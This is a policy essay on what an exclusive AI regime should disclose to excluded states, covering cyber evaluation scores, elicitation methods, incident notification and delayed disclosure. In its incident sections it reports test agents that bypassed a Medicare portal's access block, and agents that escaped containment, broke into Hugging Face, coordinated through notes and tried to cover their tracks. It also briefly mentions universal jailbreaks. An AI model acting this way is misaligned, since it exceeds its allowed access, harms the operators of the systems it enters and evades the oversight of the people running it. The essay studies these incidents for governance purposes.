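Most evaluation findings fall into Thurnherr's "Gray Area". This tier includes results from tests before deployment, if the institute shares them after deployment, and results from later tests. Detailed results would help partners agree on what models can do, but might anger the developer. Thurnherr also puts detailed evaluation methods here, including the tasks and the elicitation techniques, because a criminal could use them to draw out the same dangerous skills. The rest of the tier consists of early research results, risk estimates and forecasts.

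The "High Trust" tier covers what the institutes should not share with the network by default. It includes test results shared before deployment, access to the model before deployment, proprietary information such as weights and training secrets, and detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies. Thurnherr worries that leaked results could point a competitor towards research it had not thought promising, and that companies would stop cooperating with an institute that passed on their secrets.

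She admits that her categories are too broad, since one evaluation result may be much more sensitive than another. For example, a score and a transcript are both results, but only the transcript contains an attack. The seven levels of detail divide her categories more finely.

### When the recipient is not a partner

Thurnherr asks what Britain and America would gain from sharing with partners. Some of her placements should change when the recipient is an excluded state.

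Of Thurnherr's questions, the one about proprietary information is the least convincing for an exclusive regime. An institute that depends on voluntary cooperation has to respect trade secrets, though she notes that this would matter less if the law compelled companies to share. A regime that excludes others only because of danger doesn't have that reason to withhold findings, so its members should decide what to share mainly by what a leak would make possible. By that standard, they should still withhold weights and training secrets.

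The distinction between results shared before and after deployment also fails, because members may never release the model to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. If "deployment" means sale to the public, members could use a restricted model for years and keep every result in the most secret tier. Members should instead date deployment from the day they start using the model themselves.

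The regime should refuse to share detailed evaluation methods by default, rather than decide case by case. An allied institute can run the tests on models it has access to, but an excluded state usually has no access to the restricted model, so it would gain little from the test prompts. A leak would still do just as much harm. The state might want the prompts to test open-weight models that its companies use, but general guidance on how to test would often be enough.

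Evaluation standards and software can stay in the safest tier. AISI's testing software, Inspect, has been public since 2024, so withholding it from an excluded state would achieve nothing.

A rival with its own frontier laboratories can test any model on public sale, so it learns little from published scores. Elicitation methods would be more useful to it, because it has strong models to use them on. It would also learn from pre-release results how good the next product will be.

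### What the testers published in 2026

AISI has published its scores, although Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share them even with partner institutes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* appeared in April, when Anthropic was keeping that model from the public. Mythos Preview completed 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could do a year earlier. It was also the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

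AISI also disclosed what the model could not do and what the test left out. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections. Neither simulation had active defenders, so AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended network. The post states how much text the model could process in each attempt, but it doesn't include prompts, transcripts or a list of the flaws the model exploited.

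AISI's practice on elicitation is less consistent. With the security company Irregular, it published evidence that models succeed more often when testers let them work for longer, a finding that helps attackers as well as testers everywhere. In February, AISI also announced an automated technique for producing "universal jailbreaks" against the best-defended systems. Four months later, the American government apparently treated a narrower jailbreak as grounds for cutting off the rest of the world.

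AISI did not publish the Zero Energy results until the newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale. It had tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. The British prime minister received the findings before AISI published them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The published account describes how the network was organised, what each run cost and which protections were missing. It covers the models' work in general terms, such as analysing protocols and building their own tools.

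OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, and published an explanation of the rating with some examples. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. As evidence, it described an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gained full control of "a hardened operating system". OpenAI also announced that Astra had found two unknown flaws during a test, which the company was still reporting to the software's maintainers (Fortune, 2026). The passage Fortune quotes does not name the software, so readers learned that Astra could find new flaws but not where these two were.

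Anthropic divides chemical and biological danger into two threat models, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Its safety report for the model Mythos Preview, called a system card, lists separate evaluations for each. The division is useful to outsiders because helping a novice repeat an old attack is a different danger from helping experts invent a new one.

Members should share less detail about biology evaluations than about cybersecurity ones. Naming a task such as breaking into an office network is fairly harmless, because criminals already do it. But naming the stage of making a pathogen at which a model helped most would show an attacker where to use one, and people can't be patched against a pathogen the way software can be patched against an attack. The British government chose a broad summary in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered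 by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It announced that AI systems outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before, without identifying a model or a procedure.

Even a description in a scientific paper may reveal more than it used to. In October, AISI published a test of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, publishing a good description of a tool comes close to publishing the tool.

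### Would a label convince a sceptic?

The label "Critical" is short and almost free of risk, so members would like it to be enough. How much it should persuade an excluded state depends on how readily the members would apply it to a harmless model. Suppose a foreign official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and believes that the members always label dangerous models. If she also thinks they would label a harmless one 80% of the time, because that suits them commercially, then after seeing the label she should put the chance of danger at

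0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 35%

The label has barely changed her mind. If she thinks they would mislabel a harmless model only 10% of the time, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 81%. A label is therefore most useful between governments that already trust each other.

When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. This gives its label some credibility, because a firm that only wanted to advertise could have done so without pausing work. The label was still imprecise, because a model can qualify either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems or by attacking hardened targets when a user supplies only a general goal. SiliconANGLE noted in August that OpenAI had not specified which applied. The description OpenAI published in September fits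 the first.

Outside tests partly support OpenAI's rating. AISI saw the models form hypotheses and build custom tools in Zero Energy, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that this behaviour supports the rating. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The rating depends on what counts as "hardened", because Zero Energy was also hardened but lacked some common protections.

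Sceptics also use published scores, which is a good reason to publish them. After AISI's report on Mythos Preview, the journalist Tom Quinn wrote that Anthropic's claims were still unsettled because AISI had not shown an attack on a well-defended system. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, others argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its release had caused no catastrophe. This is a serious objection to restricting only one of the two models. Nobody could have made it if the developers had published only labels, and members with a sound case could answer it by pointing to differences in safeguards or in results on harder tests.

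A Critical label does not by itself justify denying a whole country access to a model. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra despite rating it Critical, relying on safeguards to block dangerous requests. It called Astra the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. To justify exclusion, the members would also have to show that safeguards cannot contain the danger and that comparable models are not already available elsewhere. Scores can help compare the models, but judging the safeguards requires separate tests of how easily users can bypass them.

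### Does a score advertise the capability?

Thurnherr warns that a risk estimate could encourage a criminal to seek unauthorised access to a model. The Zero Energy results might do the same. The newer Astra's median run cost $168, and its fastest about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to pass, so the results may surprise criminals too.

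But a criminal would still need the model without its safeguards, and OpenAI had already announced Astra's hacking skills in September. The score added some detail to a publicly known danger and gave defenders a reason to act. The NCSC advised British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to repair flaws in exposed systems within hours, and to disconnect old machines they cannot protect. Organisations in an excluded state can follow the same advice, and they are more likely to pay for the work if they can see the evidence.

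Excluded states also have little time. The NCSC cites AISI's finding that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and expects open models to reach comparable skills during 2027. Astra was released in September, so if that lag holds, these models could arrive between January and March. Keeping the score secret would give foreign hospitals less time to prepare, and would slow only attackers who had not been following AI progress.

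Members have more reason to withhold a test result when it reveals an ability that nobody suspected. The score would be the first proof that the ability is possible, and a rival may pursue it as a result. Members could warn the states at risk about the affected systems without disclosing how well the model did.

AISI also publishes forecasts, which give rivals some idea of what will soon be possible. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months. Later models exceeded even that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A leading laboratory can measure such a trend on its own models, but a small country's cyber agency cannot, and it has to decide now what to replace by next year.

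### Safety methods between rivals

A rival may ask for a safety method instead of a test result. Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical safety research that rivals might work on together. For each, they consider whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research and the writing of shared protocols less challenging than work on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification means checking a claim someone has already made, such as how much compute a training run used, so a well-designed method need not reveal anything new about the model. Inspectors might still see a data centre's security systems, and a partner could hide a flaw in the method and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing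 the tools in the open and paying people to find such flaws.

Protocols are low-risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. A standard for protecting model weights, for example, can specify the level of protection without describing any company's defences. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often try to write international standards that favour themselves.

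Infrastructure is harder to share safely because it has many uses. A computing cluster shared for safety research could also train a harmful model. Thurnherr lists evaluation infrastructure among the "No Brainers", but she means software such as Inspect, which Bucknall and colleagues also consider low-risk.

Evaluations raise the problem of elicitation again. Developers have built the "think step by step" trick into the instructions of some reasoning models. A rival could use a new trick of this kind to improve its own systems, and could use a good test of a dangerous skill to measure its progress towards that skill. A single published score is less helpful, because the rival cannot use it to test its own model.

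The risk of sharing findings depends on what the evaluation measures. Joint tests for bias or false statements need not reveal military secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think wide cooperation would be especially useful for testing models in many languages. Excluded states could contribute expertise there that the members lack. For example, a Kenyan institute could test whether a model's safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English. It would need supervised access to the model, but not to its weights or to the members' methods for testing cyberattacks.

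## Which safety incidents must outsiders hear about?

A safety incident is something a model has already done, whereas a test score indicates what it might do. The government asking about an incident may therefore have been harmed by it.

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI was running an internal test in which an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, had to research public spending on medicines. The agent went to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked its access to certain information, the agent bypassed the block and opened files that were not public. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

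Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November to show how slowly the news travelled. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old test and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. On 15 September the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard on 19 September, and he told the public five days later.

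The portal therefore stayed online for 88 days after the break-in. For at least 29 of those days, OpenAI knew about the breach but Australia did not. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that the company attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Australia was responsible for the last five days of the delay.

In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company should have warned those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In the first official account, in September, the deputy prime minister had described the agents' contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal".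 By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, in at least five sites.

### Why the victim's claim is the strongest

After a breach like this one, an excluded state is asking what happened inside its own computers, whereas most of its other questions would require members to reveal something about themselves. The developer has the logs, and without them the state may not know that anything needs repair. General advice to improve security would not have told Services Australia which portals to take offline.

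The claim also doesn't depend on a theory of when a regime is legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane's warning against "duty dumping" protects a bystander who happens to have useful knowledge. OpenAI's own agent had broken in, so the company was not a bystander.

International law recognises a duty to warn. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that Albania must have known about the minefield and should have warned approaching ships, whoever had laid it. The judgment is harder to apply where a government does not know what its companies' agents have done. The US government, for example, could have warned Australia in August only if OpenAI had told US officials.

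### What the victim needs, and what a copycat needs

To protect itself, an affected state needs to know what happened and when, which systems the agent entered, what it read or changed, whether it can still get in, and what to do next. Someone trying to repeat the incident would need the agent's commands, the exact route it took, and the instructions or setup that led it to try.

The two lists overlap because a repair team has to know which weakness to fix. OpenAI's email gave Services Australia a short technical description and offered supporting evidence. That was reasonable, since the weakness was in the agency's own portal. Other governments and the public could have heard about the breach without that description. If many organisations use the same faulty product, the members may also have to withhold details of the flaw until the product's maker has repaired it.

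The victim may not want the public to know either. The documents show that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement, and that ministerial staff worried the company would announce it first. Technicians need some delay to make repairs, but ministers can also use it to prepare for bad headlines. Another country with a similar portal would have wanted to hear about the breach in the meantime, so the members can't leave the decision to warn others entirely to the first victim.

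The much larger incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, is a test of this division. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into the platform. Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. This order was the reverse of what happened to Medicare.

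On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own. According to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*, hundreds of agents had escaped and worked together. They left notes for each other and tried to cover their tracks when they went beyond their assigned tasks.

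Even these few facts would be useful to a foreign regulator, because they show that the containment failed, that agents can cooperate in an attack, and that a test can lead to a real break-in that no person ordered. A criminal could do little with the number of agents or the fact that they cooperated. The agents' notes are riskier to share, because agents that plan a break-in together may write down how to do it.

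Outside reports are also more credible than a company's word alone, though METR and Redwood presumably worked from records that OpenAI supplied. But a ministry that downloads models from Hugging Face would have the more practical question of whether the agents altered any of the files it uses, and even a good account of how the agents cooperated does not answer that.

### The nuclear precedent

On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after radiation alarms sounded that morning at the Forsmark power station in Sweden. By September, governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the IAEA, which entered into force in October.

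The convention covers accidents at a state's own facilities and at those of companies under its jurisdiction. The duty to notify begins when radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happened must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, every state that is or may be physically affected, including states that are not party to the convention. Excluded states could ask for the same principle in AI, so that exposure to the danger would entitle them to a warning even though they are outside the regime.

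Article 5 lists what the notifying state must provide. Most of it has a fairly close equivalent for an AI agent that has entered somebody else's system:

| Article 5 requires | An AI notice could give |
|---|---|
| Time, location and nature of the accident | When the agent entered, whose systems, and what it did there |
| The facility or activity involved | The developer, and whether the model was in testing, internal use or public use |
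| The cause and likely development, where relevant to the release | Whether the agent still has access, and which product has the weakness |
| General characteristics of the release | What the agent read, copied or changed |
| Weather and water conditions that affect its spread | Which other systems connect to the affected one |
| Results of environmental monitoring | What the logs show, and which logs nobody has checked |
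| Protective measures taken or planned off-site | What to disconnect, repair or replace |
| Predicted behaviour of the release over time | Whether copies of the agent or its code may still be running |

The notifying state has to explain the cause only as far as it is relevant to the release that crosses the border. Its neighbours need to know where the cloud is heading, and they can learn that without seeing the reactor's design. Article 5 also requires only the information available at the time, with updates to follow. This rule prevents the mistake OpenAI made when it waited to learn more before telling anyone. Under Article 7, each party must name a contact point that is available at all hours, so a warning should not sit unread in a public mailbox.

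The duty to notify does not cover nuclear weapons accidents. Article 1 covers any nuclear reactor, wherever it is, but Article 3 says only that states "may" give notice of other nuclear accidents. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have declared that they intend to report weapons accidents voluntarily.

Members of an AI regime would almost certainly want a similar exemption for their armed forces and intelligence services. This could leave a large gap in reporting, because these bodies may use restricted models with few safeguards. A narrower exemption would let a member keep a system's purpose secret but still require it to report the system's effects. For example, a member could tell a foreign hospital that an AI system had entered its network on 3 May and that it should disconnect certain machines, without revealing the system's owner or purpose. However, no treaty would make a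 government report deliberate spying, and the hospital's government might suspect that the reported accident was a covert operation that went wrong.

The convention also depends on the responsible state to admit that something has happened. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. An international team of scientists concluded that it probably came from the southern Urals, where Russia has a nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied any accident. Other countries could at least measure the ruthenium in their own air, whereas an AI agent leaves traces only on the computers it touches, and the victim may never look for them. A state can therefore keep quiet about an AI incident much more easily, which makes a duty to report it more important.

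### What would count as crossing a border?

An AI version of the convention would need a trigger other than radiation crossing a border. Physical harm would be too narrow. Nobody was hurt in the Medicare breach, and Australian officials rated its impact as low, yet Australia needed to know about it.

A better trigger would be an AI system entering, without permission, a computer system operated by an organisation in another country. Logs can establish this fairly easily, and the developer doesn't have to judge how much harm the intrusion caused. The rule should depend on who operates the system, because the machines may be in a different country. If a Kenyan ministry keeps its records in an Irish data centre, Kenya needs the warning, and Ireland may need one too.

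This would not cover every serious incident. If thieves copied the weights of a restricted model, they might not break into any foreign system for months, but every country would be in greater danger from the day of the theft. The convention offers a useful precedent here too, since it applies when a release *may* cross a border. Members could promise to announce any theft of a restricted model's weights, giving the date and the model's general abilities. Other criminals would learn that a copy existed, but potential victims would have more use for the information.

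A third kind of event is a near miss, in which an agent tries to leave its test environment and the developer stops it. Excluded states have a reason to know how often this happens, because they are judging whether the members can control their own models. No foreign state needs an urgent warning about a near miss, so a yearly count would be enough.

Whichever trigger the members choose, their governments would need domestic laws that make companies report to them first. A national regulator will soon hear of an accident at a nuclear plant, but a government may not learn that an AI company's agent has entered a foreign website unless the company chooses to report it.

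### Who hears under the present rules

The European Union has the most detailed deadlines. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines that run from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If the problem continues, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks.

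If a five-day limit had applied to the Medicare breach from 12 August, OpenAI's report would have been due on 17 August, 24 days before the email. But under the code, reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The code gives Australia no right to be told what those reports contain.

Some EU members do not think these arrangements are enough. Before a summit of EU leaders on AI, Finland and Estonia sent a letter asking for a European response to serious AI incidents. Hungary proposed a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which cites Politico.

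California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

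The law defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception counts if a model deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. Even for incidents that do, the law allows officials to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. An anonymous yearly total can help an excluded state judge whether incidents are becoming more common, but it cannot warn a victim, because the victim cannot tell from it that it was affected.

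After President Trump's summit with President Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks, Axios reported. A Cold War precedent is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company by mistake, a quick message could stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as an attack.

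A channel of this kind serves the two countries most able to retaliate. It does not help Kenya if the same agent enters a Kenyan ministry, because Kenya has no such channel to either government and poses no threat that would persuade them to set one up. The weakest states are also the least likely to detect an AI breach themselves, so warnings given only to militarily powerful states will miss the governments that need them most.

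### The call of September 2026

Three days before Albanese announced the Medicare breach, he and 21 other leaders called for more openness about such events. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks governments and regional organisations to strengthen transparency, "including shared reporting of serious safety incidents". It also asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Norway's prime minister, who launched the call with the Finnish president, compared this institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

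Press counts of the signatories differ slightly. The Finnish list has 22 people, including the president of the European Commission. The others are leaders or ministers from 20 countries: Norway, Finland (which signed twice, through its president and its prime minister), Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU for international*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

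The two governments whose companies would have to write most of the incident reports were absent, so the call came mostly from countries that would receive them. The text sets no deadline, does not define a "serious" incident, and does not specify who would share reports with whom.

Leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). At the meeting, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures. The reports would include near misses, which airlines already study to prevent accidents, as The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong* describes. The pilot would start with common categories and a secure way to send reports. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) adds that expert talks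 are to follow, without a timetable.

Wong wants to supplement safety information that now comes largely from the developers of frontier models. His pilot could do so even without the United States, because participants can report breaches of their own systems. Australia could describe what happened to Medicare, and Singapore could then check its own portals. But victims can report only the breaches they know about, and Australia knew about the Medicare breach because OpenAI told it.

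On 13 October, about 400 scientists proposed an international body that would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). On 9 November, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined governments in a call from Paris that supports better incident reporting. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Companies that have publicly supported incident reporting will find it harder to oppose a binding rule, and OpenAI told the Australian committee that it would welcome one.

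### Would a duty to report stop companies from looking?

OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went looking. In October, the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on the search, which used AI models running on around 7,000 dedicated chips to go through about 50 petabytes of records. The discovery led to a parliamentary inquiry and a government taskforce that is considering whether the company broke the law. Given the expense and the legal risk, another company might choose not to look for such breaches.

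The incentive is easy to set out. Let *r* be what it costs a company to report an incident, including the embarrassment and the lawsuits. Let *d* be the chance that somebody else discovers an incident the company has not looked for, and *F* what the company would then have to pay. Even if the search itself were free, looking would save the company money only if

*r* < *d* × *F*

If a report costs a company $5 million and outsiders have a 5% chance of discovering an incident, the company gains from looking for incidents only if the penalty for missing one exceeds $100 million. Kwon's admission suggests that the chance of outside discovery was low in the Medicare case, so a reporting duty with modest fines could well discourage companies from looking, as critics fear.

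Companies do have motives to search for incidents even when no international duty requires it. OpenAI began its review without such a duty and has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. But the review began after the Hugging Face attack had put OpenAI in the headlines. Without a duty to search, excluded states would be relying on an embarrassing public failure to prompt each review.

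The members could lower *r* for companies that report quickly. American aviation does this for small mistakes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA, the space agency, within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, and NASA removes the names before it shares the report. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. For AI, similar terms would suit near misses, where the aim is to learn. They would suit a breach of someone else's system less well, because an anonymous report does not help the victim. The members could still promise a lower fine for a prompt warning, although the victim may resent leniency towards the company that broke in.

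They could also require companies to keep logs of their agents' activity, check a set share of them for incidents every month, and publish how much they had checked. A company could not then avoid its duty to report by declining to look. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had found no incidents involving the country's government websites. That finding is far more reassuring if the company searched all its agents' runs than if it searched 1% of them, so an excluded state should ask for the percentage along with the result.

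## Does disclosing in stages or after a delay help?

A document that is too dangerous to publish today may be harmless next year, and parts of it may be harmless now. Delayed disclosure releases information after a fixed time or once a stated condition is met. Staged disclosure releases it in steps, either from the least detailed version to the most or from the most trusted recipient to the least. Delay works because secrets lose value as other people become able to find out the same thing for themselves, so publishing them does less harm by the counterfactual test.

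### How fast an AI secret goes stale

Open-weight models offer a rough guide to how long to delay disclosure. Once anyone can download a model with the same skills as a restricted one, hiding a description of those skills protects very little. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with earlier closed models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. On average, the best closed model had reached about the same level four months earlier.

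For that figure, an open model has caught up when its score is statistically hard to distinguish from the older model's. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

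The estimate is based on only two open models, and AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than its tests showed. It also warns that the figure cannot be used to predict when open models will match the jump it saw in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

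Other tests suggest that the hardest skills take longer to spread. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. Six months is a reasonable working estimate for cyber skills in general, but it is probably too short for the most difficult attacks.

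Suppose that others can reproduce a capability in six months and the members withhold its details for 24 months. Secrecy then protects against misuse for at most six months. For the other 18, attackers have the capability anyway, so secrecy adds no protection but still prevents excluded states from holding the members accountable by examining their reasons for the restriction.

In practice the members don't know when others will catch up. Suppose the chance that nobody else has the capability halves every six months. Let *b* be what a month of secrecy is worth while the secret holds, and *c* what a month of silence costs in lost accountability. After *t* months, the members should publish if

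*b* × (1/2)^(*t*/6) < *c*

If the benefit of secrecy is initially twice the harm, members should publish after six months. If it is eight times the harm, they should wait 18 months, and a two-year delay makes sense only if the ratio is at least 16. Nobody can measure *b* and *c* precisely, but a member that asks for two years is implicitly claiming a ratio that high, and excluded states can ask it to defend the claim.

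The six-month figure doesn't fit some secrets. A benchmark score shows what an open model can do, but not when somebody will rediscover a particular training method. The address of a data centre stays useful to a saboteur as long as the building is in use. The lag was also measured while companies sold access to most of their best models and published a good deal of research, and open developers could learn from both. A regime that stopped this might lengthen the lag. Members who argue this should be able to point to later measurements in which the lag has grown.

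### Deadlines for software flaws

Computer security researchers call their practice of warning a software maker first and publishing later "coordinated disclosure". Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in its own company's products and in other firms', works to a fixed timetable, which Google Project Zero (2019) sets out in a policy it has updated since:

1. The team sends the maker a full technical report, which starts a 90-day clock.
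2. Within about a week, it announces that it has reported a flaw. It names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline.
3. If the maker releases a fix within 90 days, the team waits another 30 days for users to install it and then publishes the details.
4. If there is no fix after 90 days, the team publishes anyway. A maker that commits to a fix within the next 14 days can have that extension, but the details still come out by day 120.
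5. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker gets seven days instead of 90.

The early announcement is a trial that began in July 2025. Willis (2025) explained on the team's behalf that a chip supplier may have a fix ready long before phone makers pass it on to their customers, and that a public notice prompts the phone makers to ask for it. He called the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". Google Project Zero's public list shows, for example, that Apple received a report about its "Image Codecs" on 30 October 2026 and has until 28 January 2027. An attacker learns almost nothing from this, since everyone assumes that complicated software has flaws.

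An exclusive regime could copy the practice. On the day it restricts a model, it could announce that a cyber evaluation was the reason, name the body that holds the report, and give the report's publication date. Excluded states would then know that the report exists and could complain if it is late.

Before Project Zero adopted its timetable, its researchers spent more than ten years letting makers choose when to publish, on the theory that nobody should disclose a flaw before a fix exists. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. Under deadlines, by the team's own count up to July 2025, makers fixed 95.5% of flaws in time, though the industry also got better at repairs over those years. Even so, a rule of disclosing only once a defence exists leaves the timing to whoever is responsible for the defence, and a member that would rather not publish has a reason to be slow.

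Disclosure on a fixed date may come before the defence is ready. On 3 November 2026, six flaws on Project Zero's list were past their deadline and still unfixed, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Project Zero argues that publishing such flaws helps attackers very little, because turning one flaw into a working attack takes a lot of skill, and people with that skill can usually find flaws themselves.

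AI has weakened this argument. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned published Firefox patches into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the patches. Publishing a patch can therefore reveal the flaw to attackers while users are still exposed. If disclosure is timed to defence, it should wait until users have installed the patch, not just until one exists.

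The members could set both a trigger and a date, and publish on whichever comes first. For a particular flaw, the trigger would be that most users have the repair. For a general skill, which nobody can patch, the trigger could be that an open-weight model passes the same test. Outsiders could check this if the test were public. The date would be a backstop, which the members could extend only for reasons they had listed in advance. Project Zero has extended its deadlines in ten of 2,103 cases. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in processor design.

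A 90-day wait before publishing software flaws may be too short when an AI model finds them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 629. A company that kept strictly to its deadline at that scale could publish thousands of unpatched flaws. The deadline also has to be clear. In June, the security company VulnCheck complained that Anthropic had left ten findings undisclosed after 90 days and that Anthropic's policy seemed to contradict itself. Anthropic had elsewhere allowed itself a further 45 days, so the ten may not have been overdue. VulnCheck could raise the matter only because Anthropic had published a deadline.

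### Telling some people first

Project Zero normally refuses to give affected organisations early details of a flaw. When vendors shared reports under embargo, the team saw more leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent rules about who received them.

With Mythos Preview, Anthropic told its Glasswing partners first, under confidentiality agreements. The partners had asked for the agreements, but Anthropic later loosened them so that important findings could be shared more widely, according to Tech Brew. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the change matched what financial regulators had been requesting privately, because the programme excluded most of them. At the request of the governor of the Bank of England, Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to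 the financial system.

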